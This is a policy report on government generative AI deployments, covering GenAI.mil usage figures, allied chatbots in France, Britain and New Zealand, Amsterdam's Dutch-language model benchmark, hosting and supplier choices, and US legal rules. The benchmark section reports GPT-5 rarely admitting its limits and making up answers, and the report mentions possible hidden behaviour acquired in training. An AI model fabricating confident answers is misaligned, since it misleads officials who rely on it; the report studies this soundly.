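PubKGroup's *Five Out of Six Military Branches Have Elevated GenAI.mil* quotes a Pentagon official telling DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users in early February 2026. Michael put the total at 1.5 million on 12 June. Kelley reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and the department's figure on 31 August was slightly above 1.7 million. By these figures, GenAI.mil gained about 140,000 users a week in its first eight weeks and about 21,000 a week from February to mid-June. Growth sped up in the second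 half of June, then nearly stopped in July and August.

A unique user is anyone who has used the site at least once. Michael described his 1.5 million as people "using AI every day", but on 22 September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Half a million is about 17% of a workforce of 3 million. Nine months after Hegseth told everyone to log in, some 43% of that workforce had apparently never opened the site.

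One day after Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a slightly higher figure. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so Mazol may have been repeating a total from July, before ChatGPT's arrival brought in new people, or the weekly count may include the same person twice, once for each model. The Pentagon could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its definitions alongside the totals.

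The starting figure is just as doubtful. Michael, Mazol and Stanley all said that about 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before GenAI.mil, yet the Air Force counted 700,000 users of NIPRGPT alone. The figures are consistent only if the 80,000 were regular users, or people active at one moment, and the 700,000 were everyone who had ever tried the tool. The 80,000 may also be out of date, since AFRL announced that number of NIPRGPT users in 2024.

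The measured growth depends heavily on the baseline. Going from 80,000 to 1.7 million is a 21-fold increase. If both figures count everyone who ever tried the tool, the rise is from 700,000 to 1.7 million, or 2.4 times. If the 80,000 were regular users, the fair comparison is with the half million, and use grew about sixfold in under a year, which would still be a large increase.

### ChatGPT and Grok

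In February 2026 the War Department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. In June OpenAI expected it to debut in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. Pentagon staff got access on 31 August, more than six months after the announcement.

Grok went live the same day, although officials had listed it as a coming addition since December 2025. Perez of MeriTalk had earlier described xAI's product as already available when the Air Force adopted the platform, but the Pentagon's own releases date Grok's launch to 31 August.

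Security testing probably explains much of the delay. A former defence official said that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves tests with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, and the National Security Agency. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon boasted of "wartime speed" when the two models arrived. The long wait suggests the security checks were more thorough than that phrase implies.

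The new version, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks. A defence official recommended Gemini for search and ChatGPT for work that is mostly text. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, suggested that staff could get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers helps staff find errors when the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because the companies train on much of the same public text and all three models can repeat a mistake in an uploaded document. The department had also planned to include Claude but dropped it in a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

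### Experiment, workspace or portal

The Pentagon has now tried three ways of supplying a chatbot.

| | Experiment (NIPRGPT) | Service workspace (Army, on Ask Sage) | Commercial portal (GenAI.mil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free to users, paid from research funds with no settled future | Charged by use, so offices see the bill | Free training and access for staff, with the bill held centrally |
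| Fit to mission data | Users supplied their own files | Units load their own data, including classified data | Wide access to unclassified data, less tailored to one unit |
| Dependence on suppliers | Undisclosed commercial models and a contractor | One company's interface, several companies' models | A separate product from each model company |
| Ease of control | Air Force wrote the rules, other services could only accept or block | Army writes rules for Army data | One set of rules and defaults can reach everyone |

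Nobody has published the figures needed for a fair cost comparison. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these covered much more than a chatbot. The cost of GenAI.mil will depend on how heavily people use it. Stanley said in September 2026 that the spread of AI into every product "scares me" because there is not enough computing capacity, and that he wanted models of the right size for each task. Chiulli had made a similar point about cost when he explained the Army's block, before the department told everyone to use AI daily.

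One advantage of GenAI.mil is the range of data it can reach. The CDAO is connecting some 800 data sources, and its deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said it designed the portal to bring models to data that staff previously could not use effectively, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The War Department announced that it has also moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the site. But the data may still be wrong. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves military supplies, is still trying to establish a single authoritative source for its own records. A model connected to two conflicting stock lists can give a planner a confident answer from the wrong one.

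The most disputed point is whether GenAI.mil makes the Pentagon dependent on its suppliers. A defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". When ChatGPT and Grok arrived, the Pentagon replied that it was building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Each is right about a different kind of dependence. The department can drop one company and keep the site running, as it did without Claude. An individual office is less free to switch, because it will probably have to rebuild the instructions it saved in a custom ChatGPT before it can use them in Gemini or Grok. Ask Sage reduces that problem by keeping the data outside any one model, though the customer then depends on Ask Sage.

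Government-run tools can have the same problem. When NIPRGPT closed, its users lost their chat histories and workspaces.

The best argument for the portal is that one central office can withdraw a dangerously faulty model for everybody, whereas with separate tools each service has to notice the fault and act. But that office can also get a default wrong for 3 million people at once, as the complaint about web content shows. A portal is probably the better choice for ordinary office work, but units whose answers depend on a small, carefully chosen set of documents have good reason to keep their own workspace. Any ministry that starts with an experiment should agree on a closing date and a way to export the work before it lets people in.

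### Where the classified systems begin

GenAI.mil holds only unclassified information. Secret material belongs on a separate network, SIPRNet, and Top Secret material on another, JWICS. Language models had reached classified networks before GenAI.mil existed. DefenseScoop mentions a chatbot called SIPRGPT, and Ask Sage was already authorised there in 2025.

The Pentagon now wants commercial models on all of these networks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In September Mazol said the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, which limit information to an approved list of people. Neither his remark, which described a plan, nor the agreements show how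 many of the models were already running there.

Maven Smart System is a separate product that works with classified data. Palantir built it to combine data from many military sources and help commanders follow a battle and identify targets. Harper reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it. Captain Hetrick's GenAI Task Force builds tools for units on both Maven and GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's account of his November 2026 conference talk. The same headquarters may therefore use GenAI.mil for paperwork and Maven for operations.

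There is little public evidence about combat use. Pentagon and OpenAI officials say they do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and that the department is developing other AI for classified networks and warfighting. The best-known military product of GenAI.mil is an Army corps's operations order for an exercise. CNN reported that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, it was unclear whether that chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The incident may therefore not have involved GenAI.mil.

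GenAI.mil's mistakes can enter classified work even though the boundary between the networks keeps classified information out of GenAI.mil. A planner can summarise public reports on the unclassified site and copy the summary into a briefing marked Secret, where readers may trust it more because of the marking.

The boundary also depends on people marking documents correctly. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote on 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures were producing incorrect classifications. An Air Force notice from August had described high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools for classifying documents, with a first limited version due by early April 2027. Until marking improves, staff will keep some harmless documents out of GenAI.mil and may upload others that belong on a classified network.

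## What allied governments have deployed

Unlike the Pentagon or the State Department, an allied ministry that uses an American language model depends on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it. France has responded by building a chatbot on its own military network and signing an agreement with a French supplier. Britain and New Zealand rely much more on American software.

### France builds its own

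France's armed forces ministry began opening a chatbot called GenIAl.intradef to its staff in December 2024 (Intradef is the ministry's internal network). The Ministère des Armées (2025) announced it publicly two months later as a tool for all civilian and military staff. It also summarises and translates documents, transcribes recordings and extracts text from images. According to the ministry's *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), an in-house data and AI centre had been developing the platform since 2022.

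The chatbot runs on a cloud and computing hardware that the ministry installed on Intradef, so prompts can stay on the ministry's network. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, adapted the model to military vocabulary. In its announcements, the ministry did not name the original model, give the number of users or specify how sensitive uploaded documents are allowed to be.

Guillaume Vimont, who heads the data and AI centre, stressed that only staff make the decisions. Olivier Aguillon, a major working on AI for the armed forces staff, wants officers to spend the time they save on the stages of planning that need the most thought. That is a better goal than total hours saved, because the ministry could check whether officers spend longer on those stages. Neither man explained who checks a summary before a commander relies on it.

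In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that it covers the armed forces, the ministry's own services and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral said it would deploy its products on French infrastructure and train models further on defence data. The agreement runs for three years, according to *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (Army Recognition, 2026). It does not establish that Mistral supplies the model behind GenIAl.intradef, which opened a year before the award.

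AMIAD oversees the agreement. Since it also adapted the chatbot's model, its engineers may end up judging tools they helped to make. But they have more expertise and equipment than most ministries. In October 2024, when AMIAD was about to hire its 100th engineer, the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it was acquiring Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI. In June 2026 the ministry declared defence AI an essential security interest and said it must control the technology from design to deployment, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle*, which reproduces its statement.

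### Britain's diplomats get Copilot

In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers and officials at the British Foreign Office could use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. In *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, the junior minister Seema Malhotra (2026) replied that the department had cleared only one generative AI tool, Microsoft Copilot, and that all staff could use it. She said Copilot met "the appropriate security standards" but did not give the highest security marking of the material it may handle.

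In March 2025, while Copilot was still on trial, another minister, Catherine West, told Parliament it was "possible" that officials had used it to draft answers to parliamentary questions (West, 2025, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). She said every answer is reviewed. Her wording suggests that the department did not record which drafts contained machine-written text. If so, reviewers could not have known which ones needed a closer look.

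Malhotra (2025), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, told Parliament that the Foreign Office has also used AI to translate, classify documents and analyse data under an acceptable-use policy. The department gives more detail about a smaller tool that sorts its incoming letters. According to its public transparency record, the tool looks up earlier replies and picks out letters that belong with other departments, such as visa enquiries, while staff write and sign every new reply. Such a narrow task is easier to check because someone can count the letters that went to the wrong place.

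### British defence uses several tools at once

The British defence ministry launched a test version of its chatbot, Chat-MoD, in early 2025. The ministry's equipment agency, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), designed it with the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre. *Move over Chat GPT*, an article in the British Army magazine *Soldier*, gives early figures of more than 2,000 users and 10,000 queries a day. If both are daily figures, users averaged about five queries each per day.

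Chat-MoD draws on internal and external sources. A US defence official objected to this kind of mixture in GenAI.mil. *Soldier* magazine suggested that troops could use Chat-MoD to generate weather forecasts for a given location. A language model cannot forecast weather itself, so it can only pass on a forecast found by its search or make one up.

DE&S built a more restricted chatbot for questions about cyber security and data protection rules, such as the minimum security requirement for a project. It uses an OpenAI model in the ministry's cloud. Staff can limit it to a chosen set of defence documents, and it links to them. DE&S claims that this makes accuracy "as high as possible", but does not give an error rate. The agency also plans to study the questions people ask to find out where they need training. DE&S has not identified the supplier of Chat-MoD, and its use of OpenAI here does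 not show that OpenAI supplies Chat-MoD too.

In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to supply the ministry with a cloud for sensitive work. Describing its own product, the company says the system is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It also promises that critical data will stay on British territory under the ministry's direct control, and that the platform will later offer Google's AI tools.

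UK defence leaders want to go much further. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a Ministry of Defence letter to all staff, they aim to provide the most advanced models at every classification as soon as possible. They plan to work with the US government to get access to American models, while avoiding dependence on any single supplier. They also call for "a cultural shift to move away from scepticism" and promise to give every civil servant an AI objective. Scepticism about AI in general may well slow adoption, but the ministry needs staff to be sceptical of individual answers when they check them. A manager who has to meet an AI objective could easily discourage both kinds of scepticism.

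Officials may use approved models to draft policy and even legislation, but they remain responsible for the result, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament (*Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence has named a senior officer for responsible AI in each of 17 defence organisations. These officers submit annual statements, backed by evidence that auditors can examine, but do not test or certify systems themselves. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its public summary of the statements, the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage".

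The public learns little about individual tools. Pollard (2026), in *Electronic Warfare*, said that the ministry does not routinely discuss how its AI projects perform, for reasons of national security. That policy is reasonable for the cyber defence project he was asked about, but less convincing for a chatbot that answers questions about data protection. The number of systems is also unclear. Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, counted two AI contracts since July 2024 but said that many more contracts include some AI.

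The UK Ministry of Defence may also struggle to judge the AI models it buys. Its procurement staff have lacked the resources to evaluate whether a model is reliable and secure, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers can try out up to 100 models at once on defence tasks, is a partial remedy. The ministry intends to use it to choose candidates, with fuller tests before deployment.

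### New Zealand releases a risk assessment

Copilot Chat is the only AI tool that the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) has approved for all its personnel. They may not enter anything above RESTRICTED, the country's lowest national security classification, and must review the output. The force disclosed this in reply to a request under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law.

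After another request, the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) released its May 2025 risk assessment of the free version of Copilot, which works mainly from public web pages and can use the force's own documents only if a user uploads them. This restriction protects against a common danger of workplace search tools, which can turn up files that a colleague forgot to restrict. It also makes Copilot less useful, since staff can't ask it what the force already knows about a subject.

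The New Zealand Ministry of Defence gets its computer services, including Copilot Chat, from the separate New Zealand Defence Force. The ministry was still updating its AI policy after Copilot Chat arrived. A small ministry can reasonably rely on a larger agency's security review, but it needs rules for its own staff before they start using the tool.

### How Amsterdam tests models in Dutch

None of these governments published an accuracy score when it announced its chatbot. The City of Amsterdam has shown how a public body can produce one. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the city chose its tests and reports the results for more than 30 models. The project concerns municipal work, but a foreign ministry that works in a language other than English faces the same problem, because most tests are in English and a model's results do not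 carry over reliably to other languages.

The team first asked nine of the city's own experts, including AI managers, policymakers and a diversity officer, what mattered in a model. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5. Inclusion ranked highest, with a 5 from six of the seven, followed by factual accuracy. In discussion, the experts said they could accept a model that failed to answer if it was open about its limits, so the team decided to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

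It also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, who cared most about quality and accuracy and much less about inclusion and energy use. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users may not be aware of the wider risks. They may also see more of the chatbot's mistakes. Either way, a ministry that consults only its policy staff will probably test for different things than one that asks its desk officers.

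The city settled on factual accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. For accuracy, the team took 100 questions from each of three established English tests and used GPT-4o to translate them into Dutch. For honesty, it used many different models to generate Dutch prompts that should not get a direct answer, then checked, filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 530. Some of these prompts rest on a false premise, while others leave out necessary information or ask about events after the model's training ended. The team compared judgements made by models with those made by people, then used a panel of three models to judge the replies. The honesty score is the share of prompts for which the reply acknowledged the problem.

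To measure bias, the researchers looked for stereotypes in answers to ambiguous questions about people, and for differences by gender and country of origin in simulated hiring decisions. They found that a higher price does not mean a less biased model.

The results for accuracy and honesty were more surprising.

| Model | Factual accuracy (1 to 5) | Admitted its limits | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
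| GPT-5 | 4 | 14% | $0.87 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 4 | 21% | $0.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 21% | $0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 43% | $1.55 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 41% | $0.15 |

GPT-5 had the best accuracy score of any model and the worst honesty score. Its responses acknowledged the problem on about 74 of the 530 prompts, compared with about 228 for the older GPT-4o. If an officer asked what a minister said at a summit the minister did not attend, a model that behaved as GPT-5 did in this test would usually make up a speech. Samson and colleagues suspect that recent training rewards confident answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess.

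The team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use. Its low honesty score is a good reason for a ministry to run the same test with its own settings, but not enough to justify rejecting the model outright.

The summary test is less convincing. It used news articles translated into Dutch and scored each summary by its similarity to a reference summary. All but three of the scored models got 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-5 got 2, while EuroLLM 9B, a small European model with the lowest accuracy grade, got 5. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 wrote in a different style, not that it understood the articles less well. The test also could not show whether a model would leave a warning out of a summary of forty cables.

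Models made for Dutch did not do especially well. Fietje 2 got the lowest grade for both accuracy and honesty, and cost seven times as much per prompt as Mistral Small. Another Dutch model, GEITje, was the only one to get the top grade for rewriting official text in plain language, but it also got the lowest grade for accuracy. A ministry might reasonably use it only to simplify a letter that an official has already checked.

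### Who makes the model and who runs it

Who makes a language model and who owns the machines it runs on are separate questions, but ministries often treat them as a single choice between an American product, a European supplier and an open-weight model, which others can download and run. Britain's contract with Google puts an American company's technology in an isolated British cloud, and France plans to run a French company's models on French infrastructure. Copilot users depend on Microsoft for both the product and its hosting.

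The Amsterdam results suggest that a European supplier can compete for routine work. Mistral's larger models got the same accuracy grade in Dutch as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Mistral Small, an open-weight model that the team ran on a single graphics processor, was one grade lower. The test used short questions, so it does not measure performance on long analytical tasks or work by agents, where the newest American models may have a much larger lead. British defence leaders evidently think that lead matters, because they are seeking Washington's help to get those models.

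Running costs probably should not decide the matter. At the prices Samson and colleagues calculated, Chat-MoD's 10,000 queries a day would cost about $1.50 with Mistral Small and $15.50 with GPT-4o. Questions about long documents would cost more, and a ministry's own machines cost money even when idle. But the difference is tiny compared with a £400 million cloud contract or the salaries of a hundred engineers.

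A ministry that runs its own model decides when to change it. This matters because test results apply only to the version tested, and a supplier that updates a hosted model can make them out of date overnight. But the ministry must also do all the maintenance, including fixing security flaws, installing better models and repeating the tests. France spent about two years on its platform before opening the chatbot to staff. A smaller foreign ministry could share a system with its defence ministry, as New Zealand's defence bodies do, or with other departments at home. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), for example, describes work by Britain's trade department on running models itself.

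American suppliers are also subject to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities with a valid legal order require a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. An air-gapped system reduces this risk if the company cannot reach the data. It does not guarantee future supply, because the US government could restrict exports of new models or the company could fall out with its customer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this can happen even within one country. France avoids the American legal problem by using a French supplier, but still relies on one company for improvements. Nobody can remotely withdraw an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, though the licence may limit its use.

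Open-weight models are also easier to inspect. Engineers can freeze a version, repeat a test under identical conditions and examine the model's internal calculations. Samson and colleagues could not measure the energy use of models they accessed through a company's servers. But access to a model does not reveal its training data. The Swiss developers of Apertus publish that as well, but the larger version of their model received only grade 2 for accuracy. An open-weight model's origin still matters. Running Alibaba's Qwen on a ministry's own machines would keep cables away from Alibaba, but would not rule out a slant or hidden behaviour acquired in training.

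An American commercial tool is probably good enough for ordinary letters and public documents, provided that the ministry can move its work elsewhere. The case for running a model on the ministry's own machines is much stronger for cables that name local contacts. A slightly weaker model is acceptable for those cables because most of the work is summary and search, and because the ministry can keep testing the same version on its own documents. An open-weight model is no easier to oversee than Copilot unless the ministry has people who can run those tests.

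### The systems compared

In this table, "not published" means that the government statements described above do not contain the information. The users column shows who has access to the tool, though far fewer people may use it.

| System | Supplier | Data level | Users | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenIAl.intradef, France | Ministry's own platform, original model not published | Not published | All ministry staff, number of active users not published | Staff make all decisions, test results not published |
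| Mistral agreement, France | Mistral AI | Not published | Armed forces, ministry services and affiliated bodies | French infrastructure, oversight by AMIAD |
| Copilot, UK Foreign Office | Microsoft | Not published | All staff | Security clearance and an acceptable-use policy, test results not published |
| Chat-MoD, UK defence | Not published | Not published | More than 2,000 in early 2025 | Training for users, annual statements from each defence organisation |
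| Compliance chatbot, UK defence | OpenAI | Not published | DE&S staff, number not published | Answers from chosen documents, with links |
| Copilot Chat, New Zealand Defence Force | Microsoft | Up to RESTRICTED | All personnel | Risk assessment, staff must review output |

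## Working out which laws and policies apply

Before using a chatbot for a new task, an American official has to find out, in order, whether the tool runs on a national security system, whether the use is high-impact, which department's policy covers it, and whether that policy is binding or only advisory. The order matters because the main federal rule on AI doesn't cover national security systems, and an official who starts with another question can waste time on rules that don't apply. European officials mostly have to ask what the tool is for.

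### Is it a national security system?

US law defines a national security system by what it does, regardless of which department owns it. The term covers any government information system involving intelligence work, national security codes and ciphers, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless they are used for routine business such as payroll and personnel. Systems kept at all times under procedures for protecting classified information are included too.

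The generative AI on the State Department's classified network therefore runs on a national security system. StateChat, which handles sensitive but unclassified text, presumably does not, and neither does GenAI.mil when a clerk uses it to rewrite a leave policy. A system's security approval file should record whether it is a national security system, so that users don't have to work it out from the statute.

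The main rule for ordinary systems is M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 (Executive Office of the President, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). It legally binds only agencies, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. OMB explicitly excluded AI in national security systems (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). Its purchasing memo, M-25-22, has a similar exemption (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). A later memo on language models, M-26-04, is also not binding for these systems, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

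The Biden administration had covered the excluded systems in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 and the accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024). The framework specified that every federal use of AI fell under either its own rules or OMB's memo. It also banned some uses. For example, agencies could not let AI make the final decision on someone's refugee or asylum status, or circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

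President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September to issue a new policy, which should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date. Departments must update their own rules after the new policy is issued. An official on a classified network should ask her department's chief AI officer what is now in force, because some of it may not be public. She should not rely on the 2024 lists, which are still easy to find online.

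Readers disagree about what Trump's memorandum does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, objects that the memorandum does not replace the old framework with a comparable one. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a turn towards caution. The text gives some support to both views. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, asks for standard testing methods within 120 days, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. But a general demand for reliability gives a desk officer much less guidance than a list of banned uses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* covers only cybersecurity for the same systems.

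### Is the use high-impact?

Outside national security systems, the duties under M-25-21 depend on how people use the output, so the same chatbot can be high-impact in one office and not in another. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* gives this definition from a Homeland Security directive that refers to OMB's memo.

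According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, agencies must test a tool before deploying it for high-impact uses, write an impact assessment, monitor performance continuously and give people a meaningful chance to intervene. They can waive some of these controls but must disclose the waiver publicly. None of these duties applies to other uses, so M-25-21 does not require the State Department to test how well StateChat summarises a newspaper.

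OMB lists purposes it presumes are high-impact, but the agency makes the final determination. The phrase "principal basis" gives the agency a lot of discretion, because an official can say that a summary was only one input to her decision even if she read nothing else. The promotion boards are a hard case. If StateChat chose the members, its output was certainly the principal basis for that choice. But the department, which wanted to use the tool, decides whether choosing the evaluators has a significant effect on the careers of the people they evaluate.

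The definition also mentions effects on strategic assets, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified. This seems to mean that the decision itself must affect the information, as when a model's output determines whether the government releases a document. On that reading, a StateChat question about a sensitive cable is not automatically high-impact.

### Which department's policy, and does it bind?

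Rules on handling information apply alongside rules on AI. *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), from the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), gives agencies guidance on using AI with classified and controlled unclassified information. Older orders and regulations limit who may handle that information, and they bind staff regardless of their department's AI policy.

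The Pentagon's best-known AI policy is a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which has six tenets:

- Governance: oversight and accountability across the department and within each part of it.
- Warfighter trust: training, testing and real-time monitoring, so that troops have good reason to rely on a system.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: risk management from design and purchase through to use.
- Requirements validation: responsible AI as part of the formal statement of what a system must do.
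- Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities and allies, including on international norms.
- AI workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people with the necessary skills.

These are goals for an institution, and a user can't easily turn them into a yes or no. They are also weaker than a formal instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, said in an NPR report published by KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction". She said the department has signalled that staff should implement the tenets.

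MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a binding instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers may put non-public Pentagon information into generative AI only if the tool runs on the department's own systems and has its approval. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The instruction covers only software development, so a planner who uses the same chatbot to draft an order has no duty of review under it.

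The State Department's binding internal rules belong in the Foreign Affairs Manual. The July 2026 playbook is only advice to other agencies, so a diplomat can't cite it as permission to use StateChat for a particular task. She is bound by the department's separate guidance on responsible use only where the manual or her terms of access require her to follow it.

### Hegseth's January 2026 memo

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wanted staff to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He told the department to remove "blockers" in areas including security approvals, testing and certification, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered that contracts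 allow "any lawful use" of a model.

He reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Emil Michael was blunter, saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Michael also thinks the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

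This view has considerable merit. Delay causes harms that no incident report records, such as when staff spend hours on work a model could do or keep using public chatbots. Keeping an old model can also be riskier if a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

Critics think the memo sacrifices safeguards for speed. Defense One (2026) went slightly beyond the text when it counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers that the strategy would eliminate. Hegseth did not list responsible AI as a blocker, but in a separate passage he redefined it as the use of models without ideological "tuning" or supplier restrictions on lawful military use. He did not repeal the six tenets, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which could weaken them. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the wider push as a shift in who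 holds authority over decisions.

The memo's measures of success are a more concrete problem. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the deployment speed of seven flagship projects, including GenAI.mil. He made usage and mission impact the main grounds for future funding and did not ask for an error rate. A project leader who delays a launch by a month to fix bad summaries will look slower, and the benefit will appear in the figures only if someone finds a way to count it as "mission impact".

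Events since January do not show that speed has overridden every other concern. ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil after the Pentagon announced it, and the September software instruction added mandatory human review. But these are mostly protections for data and code, and the office responsible for the wider checks had filled only three of its ten posts. For routine drafting, Hegseth is probably right that delay is the larger risk, because errors are easy to fix. He made no exception for work where errors are serious or hard to spot, though nobody has published the evidence needed to compare the risks of delay and error in that work.

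### What Congress has required

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so it cannot set aside the requirements in the defence authorisation acts that Congress passes each year. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to create a team under the head of the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish it, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

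A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year for military or administrative work, and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil has several thousand times that many users and very probably meets the second condition, because it holds sensitive information on all parts of the department. Its assessment could still come almost 25 months after its launch. If the Pentagon meets Hegseth's 30-day target in the meantime, the models it assesses will not be the ones staff first came to rely on.

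The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek and AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, subject to case-by-case waivers. Congress gave the State Department lighter duties. The department must report to Congress on its technology projects and write guidelines for tracking its use of commercial clouds overseas, and it may run a pilot programme to build "a data and AI culture" at embassies. None of the listed provisions requires the department to assess StateChat as the Pentagon must assess GenAI.mil.

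The defence bills for fiscal 2027 were still pending in July 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in military AI and set up a repository of system failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The new AI rules mainly concern weapons, and Liang thought it uncertain whether they would become law.

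| US rule | Who must follow it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 act | The Pentagon, for major AI systems | Congress |
| M-25-21 | Agencies, outside national security systems | OMB, or the agency for some high-impact duties if it discloses the waiver |
| NSPM-11 | Departments that do national security work | The president |
| Software instruction, September 2026 | Pentagon developers | Pentagon leaders, including the Barrier Removal Board |
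| Six tenets, 2021 | Nobody strictly, though the Pentagon expects staff to apply them | No waiver needed |

Hegseth's wording leaves one doubt about this table. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which could seem to include M-25-21 because it is not a statute. A Pentagon board presumably cannot cancel a White House order, but Hegseth's memo does not rule this out.

### Europe looks at the purpose

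The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who runs them. France's GenIAl.intradef is outside the Act as long as the armed forces ministry uses it only for defence.

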